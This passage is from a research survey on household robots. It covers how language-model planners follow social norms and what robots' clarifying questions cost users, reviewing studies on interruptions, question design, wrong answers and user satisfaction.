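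How much weight a planner gives a rule is a separate problem, because some failures remain even when it knows the rule. The planners in *NormAct* still broke the rule in more than a third of trials when it was stated. Some of these were failures of skill, as at the road crossing, but others came from trading off the norm against the goal. The models in *RobotValues* often recognised the value an action represented but still chose a different action.

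This account is partly a guess, because no study has yet measured all three abilities on the same models, scenes and norms. It does explain why a remedy can work in one case and fail in another. Adding general rules helps little if the robot misses the relevant part of the scene. Describing the scene helps with detection but won't stop a planner from putting the task ahead of the constraint. A fixed limit in the controller does prevent this, because the planner can't override it, but the system must still detect the laptop under the soup for the limit to apply.

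A broad reminder raised compliance by 19 points without extra input from the user, but in the experiment a person had chosen a reminder to suit each task. A household robot would have to choose its own or use the same one for every task, and "please be considerate" might raise compliance much less than "please follow traffic rules".

### Whose expectations the studies measured

The phrase "what people expect" covers very different sources in these studies:

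| Study | Who decided what was expected |
|---|---|
| Strimling and colleagues | 555 people in the United States |
| Abrams and colleagues | The researchers, with votes from 210 people recruited online |
| Zhao and colleagues | The researchers |
| Li and colleagues | The researchers, who made the norms arbitrary on purpose |
| Kim and colleagues | The stated rules of invented households |
| Han and colleagues | Language models playing characters based on people from 64 countries |

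The 24.7% from *NormAct* is therefore the share of trials in which planners did what the researchers thought proper. Most people would probably agree with the researchers about queues and running taps. They might agree less about the scene where a friend asks for help finding his ball and the agent walks through an open bedroom door to get it, since some guests would take the request as permission. Participants in the study of mugs and spatulas often departed from what the researchers expected, so it would be useful to survey people about *NormAct*'s scenes too. Danger may be easier to agree on. A 2024 model given no written rules matched people's labels on about 84% of ASIMOV's instructions.

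None of the studies compares the expectations of people in different countries. Strimling and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the norms of societies culturally distant from the United States. The Seollal episodes show that a model can follow one Korean family's customs when given them as rules, but not that it knows what an unfamiliar family would expect. Characters based on respondents from 64 countries add variety to the scenes, but their reactions reflect how language models portray those countries.

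The studies also provide little evidence about what people expect of robots. The American participants rated human behaviour, and *NormAct* gives its agent a human role, with instructions such as "You need to wash your hands". People may hold robots to different standards. Anna might let a flatmate into her room to look for a ball but object to a robot with a camera, or she might mind the robot less because it won't tell anyone that her room is messy.

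## What questions cost the people who answer them

Researchers who want robots to ask usually count the questions without measuring how much each one burdens the person answering. Ren and colleagues also assume that the answer is correct, and He and colleagues give every question the same penalty. Those who want robots to infer the answer instead, such as Kwon and colleagues, start from the view that questions are a burden. The two groups disagree about how much questions burden people, which experiments can measure. A few studies have measured parts of that burden: the interruption, the effort of answering, the mistakes people make, and how they feel about the robot afterwards.

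### Interruptions

The most direct test is *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023). Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each memorised ten related words, such as film titles, and walked to one of four stations to write them down. Each station needed a pen of a particular colour, which a mobile robot fetched. On the way, the robot asked where the person was going. An operator secretly controlled the robot, so every participant had the same experience.

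Each participant did one round without a question and then, in random order, 15 rounds with one. Those 15 rounds differed in the distance to the robot (from 1.2 to 5 metres), when the robot asked (at the start or on the way) and how it worded the question. It could name a whole station, ask about a single shape on the station's sign, or ask "What station are you going to?"

Participants remembered only slightly fewer words when the robot interrupted them with questions, but they rated the robot as significantly less helpful. A robot designer could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much questions burden people, depending on which measure they used.

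Both results should be read with some caution. The round without a question always came first, so practice at memorising may have hidden some of the questions' negative effect in later rounds. The robot also brought the right pen whatever participants answered, so they never saw an answer improve the help they got. This may have made the robot seem more annoying than one that needed to ask.

Timing has a clearer effect in computer work. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bailey and colleagues. People worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety when a system interrupted them during a task than when it interrupted them at a natural break. The experiment didn't involve a robot, but it suggests that a household robot should wait for a natural break before asking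 a question, such as when the user has put down a pan.

A robot can also save its questions and ask them together. In one of two human studies for *ProCompNav*, participants could do other things at their computer while a simulated robot explored a room, and a sound alerted them when it had a question. Each participant tried two sessions of three yes-or-no questions, one where the questions came together after a long wait and one where they came at intervals. Participants preferred to get them together. They had a picture of the object in front of them throughout, so they didn't have to remember anything between questions, though they might at home.

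### The effort of answering

In the other *ProCompNav* study, participants answered yes-or-no questions by pressing a button and open questions by typing. For each of five objects, they answered both kinds and then chose the one they found more comfortable. They preferred the yes-or-no questions.

Yes-or-no questions probably shorten people's replies by much less than the benchmark results suggest, because those results come from a simulated user that gave very long answers. In one set of scenes, a robot that asked open questions needed 1.2 questions and 110 tokens (words or parts of words) of reply per search. With yes-or-no questions, it needed 2.2 questions but only 4 tokens of reply, and its success rate rose from 10.5% to 23.7%. When asked about a cabinet's colour, most people would have just said "brown", but the simulated user also discussed the sheen of the varnish and which hardwoods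 the finish resembled.

The content of a question also affects how hard it is to answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) asked 1,200 people online to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful for identification they were. For cups, colour ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.45, while material averaged 3.19 and size 4.51. Text ranked highest for books and drinks.

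This suggests that "the plastic one or the metal one?" is a fairly poor question. If one bowl is white and the other grey, "the white one or the grey one?" would probably be easier to answer, and the robot can work out the material once it knows which bowl the user means.

Their system uses the rankings to choose a question, but only to break ties. It first calculates the information gain of each feature, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty from learning it:

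information gain = uncertainty before asking − average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose there are four equally likely cups, each made of a different material. Two are white, one is blue and one is red. The uncertainty before asking is 2 bits. Asking about material removes all of it, while asking about colour removes 1.5 bits on average, because "white" still leaves two cups. The system would therefore ask about material, which people ranked fifth of six features for cups. A rule that traded off ease against information might well pick colour, since half the time that question alone would also identify the cup.

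To test the questions, the researchers photographed 120 scenes on a university campus and recruited people through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant answered three questions about a scene, one from each method, and ranked the questions by how easy they were. A vision-language model then tried to identify the object from the answer. The comparison used only cases where one well-chosen question was enough.

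| Who chose the question | Object identified | Average ease rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model, limited to one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ease to break ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The full method did best on both measures. People found the model's one-feature questions (middle row) easier than its unrestricted ones, but their answers identified the object less often.

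It's hard to tell how much the ease rankings contributed, because no condition used information gain alone. The published examples also differ in format. For the books, the full method asked about "the red, orange or white one", while the one-feature version asked only which colour the user wanted. Listing the options may have helped as much as choosing the right feature.

### Questions about how to do a task

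Constraints are harder to ask about than objects, since a user may never have thought about how close a mug should pass to a laptop. A robot can show the user two possible motions and ask which is better. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested whether it helps to tell people what such a question is about.

Merker and colleagues' robot starts with demonstrations and sorts the task's features into three groups: those the user taught well, those the demonstrations left unclear, and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the unclear ones, and gives almost no weight to the irrelevant ones. The researchers call this starting belief an informed prior. The robot then picks the pair of motions whose comparison should teach it the most. It can also explain which feature is unclear and ask the user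 to concentrate on it.

Twelve people compared simulated motions of an arm carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers told them the arm should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and a person. Each participant tried the ordinary and informed priors, both with and without explanations, and answered 20 questions in each of the four conditions.

| Effect of the explanation | F(1,11) | p | Partial η² |
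|---|---|---|---|
| Robot learned the objectives better | 71.92 | <0.001 | 0.867 |
| Questions were easier to answer | 15.31 | 0.002 | 0.582 |
| Purpose was easier to understand | 6.66 | 0.026 | 0.377 |
| Lower workload | 16.37 | 0.002 | 0.598 |
| Better able to express what the robot needed to learn | 2.96 | 0.113 | 0.212 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It tends to be high when the same people try every condition, but these effects are still large. The informed prior had an even larger effect on what the robot learned, with a partial η² of 0.920, but no detectable effect on workload. Choosing a more informative question therefore helped the robot, and explaining the question helped both the robot and the person.

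People did not clearly prefer the explanations, though, and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). One participant liked knowing which feature to watch, but another wasn't sure how to weigh it against the rest. Simulations support the second participant's concern. When only one feature was unclear and the simulated user concentrated on it, the robot learned quickly at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

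The study gave the robot the correct list of unclear features and gave people the objectives. In a home, the robot may misjudge what it doesn't know, and the owner may not have decided what they want. Merker and colleagues also compared their participants' workload with that of 12 other people who had physically guided a robot arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 versus 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

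Questions can also help the person by showing what the robot has and hasn't learned. In an online study for *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), 50 people correctly worked out what a robot had learned from its questions alone. They did about as well when each question covered all three of the robot's preferences as when it covered one (F(1,49) = 0.20, p = 0.66). This is a reason to combine questions, although according to the paper, the advantage will probably break down with more preferences.

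### When the answer is wrong

In the test on campus scenes, 11.5% to 26.3% of questions failed to identify the object, depending on the method. The model caused some of those failures, so these rates don't measure human error, but they make 15% a reasonable rate of wrong answers to try.

For the robot that has to empty one of two bowls and is 70% sure it is the plastic one, asking is worthwhile when c, the penalty for asking, is below 0.3(1 + L), where L is the penalty for emptying the wrong bowl. That limit applies when the user is always right. If the user names the wrong bowl 15% of the time, the expected value of asking falls from 1 − c to 0.85 − 0.15L − c, and the limit on c halves to 0.15(1 + L).

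The loss depends on how sure the robot was to begin with. With L at 1, the most a question can be worth is:

| Robot's confidence in the likelier bowl | User always right | User wrong 15% of the time | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the reply "the metal one" leaves only a 39% chance that the user means the metal bowl, so the robot should do the same thing whichever answer it gets. A robot that is already 90% sure gains nothing by asking "just to be safe", unless it is willing to check a surprising answer with a second question.

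Errors also build up over several questions. *ProCompNav* discards every candidate that contradicts an answer. If it asks three questions and each answer is right 85% of the time, the intended object survives all three in only about 61% of cases. Merker and colleagues' robot is more forgiving because it treats an answer as evidence. If motion A scores R_A on the user's objectives and motion B scores R_B, it assumes that

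P(user picks A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

When option A is better by one point, the user is expected to pick it 73% of the time, so a single pick of the other option doesn't show that A is worse.

*OntoPlan* includes a test with ten ambiguous household instructions in a simulated home. In one condition, every question the system asked got the same automatic reply, "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning." In the other, a person answered the questions. The system reached the goal in 1 of 10 cases with the automatic reply and 8 of 10 with the person's answers.

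In one of the two remaining failures, the user explained that the plates belonged in the cupboard in the same room, but the robot still did not put them in the right place. In one of the successes, the robot asked whether the thing that broke during cooking was a drawer or a vegetable basket. The user was able to reply that it was the oven because the robot did not limit answers to its own two options.

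The jump from one to eight is large, but the paper reports no human participants, so somebody on the project probably wrote the replies. Some of them, such as "book_203" and "My bedroom is number 8", use the system's own labels. A resident would be more likely to say "the one with the torn cover", and the robot would then have to work out which book that was.

### Satisfaction and trust

Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues tested whether people are happier with a system that asks. Their 2026 system *CLARA* (not the 2023 method) takes a photograph of a messy scene and a request such as "tidy the desk up". A language model asks where things should go and writes a full description, and image software produces a picture of the result for the user to check. Six people tried three tasks with three systems and gave ratings from 1 to 5:

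| System | Matches my intention | Satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no questions | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 after *CLARA*'s questions | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| *CLARA* | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same model made the pictures in both. Asking questions more than doubled both ratings, so these users evidently didn't mind answering when the alternative was a picture they didn't want. Even so, the rating for how well the pictures matched their intentions stayed just below the middle of the scale. The study didn't test having users write a detailed request at the start, which might have worked as well with less conversation. It also used models from early 2025, reported no significance test, and didn't involve moving real objects.

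Correcting a robot may be easier on users than answering its questions, as long as someone is watching it. In a restaurant experiment, Terashima and colleagues gave customers a tablet with one button, which signalled to a robot waiter only that something had gone wrong. A language model then inferred the mistake. Deliveries succeeded in 43 of 50 trials with the button and 21 of 38 without it. Average anxiety on a five-point scale was 2.2 with the button and 3.1 without it. A different group of 36 people answered the questionnaire in each condition.

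The button does not account for all of this. It rescued 8 deliveries, so 35 of the 50 (70%) would have succeeded without it, compared with 55% in the trials that had no button. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having the button made people less anxious, but the customers who had it also saw the robot succeed more often. Some customers did not notice mistakes even when standing close by.

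None of these studies measured trust directly. Helpfulness, anxiety and satisfaction are related to trust, but someone can find a robot's questions tiresome and still trust the robot more because it asks them.

### From one session to several weeks

The amount of contact in these studies was small, and some of the answers did not come from users at all:

| Source | Who answered | Amount of contact |
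|---|---|---|
| Mannem and colleagues | 30 people with a physical robot | 15 questions |
| *ProCompNav*, human studies | People at a screen | About 8 to 10 minutes |
| Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh | Crowd workers looking at photographs | Three questions per scene |
| Merker and colleagues, user study | 12 people watching simulated motions | 80 questions |
| *CLARA* | 6 people looking at pictures | Three tasks with each system |
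| *OntoPlan* | A person, outside a user study | Ten short dialogues |
| *ProCompNav*, benchmark | A vision-language model | About two questions per search |
| Merker and colleagues, simulations | A formula for how people choose | No people |

No study in the table followed people through weeks of living with a robot, and none varied how many questions the robot asked per day. Annoyance might grow as the questions accumulate, or it might fade if the robot remembers the answers and people can see that it asks less each week. People may also become careless and press "yes" just to make the robot go away, which would raise the error rate as the robot came to rely on their answers.

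The participants were answering questions about their own task. In a shared household, a robot may have to interrupt Anna to ask whether it can use her bowl for her flatmate's soup. Because the answer helps him rather than her, she may put up with fewer questions than he would. The participants had also agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas people at home can walk away from the robot's questions.
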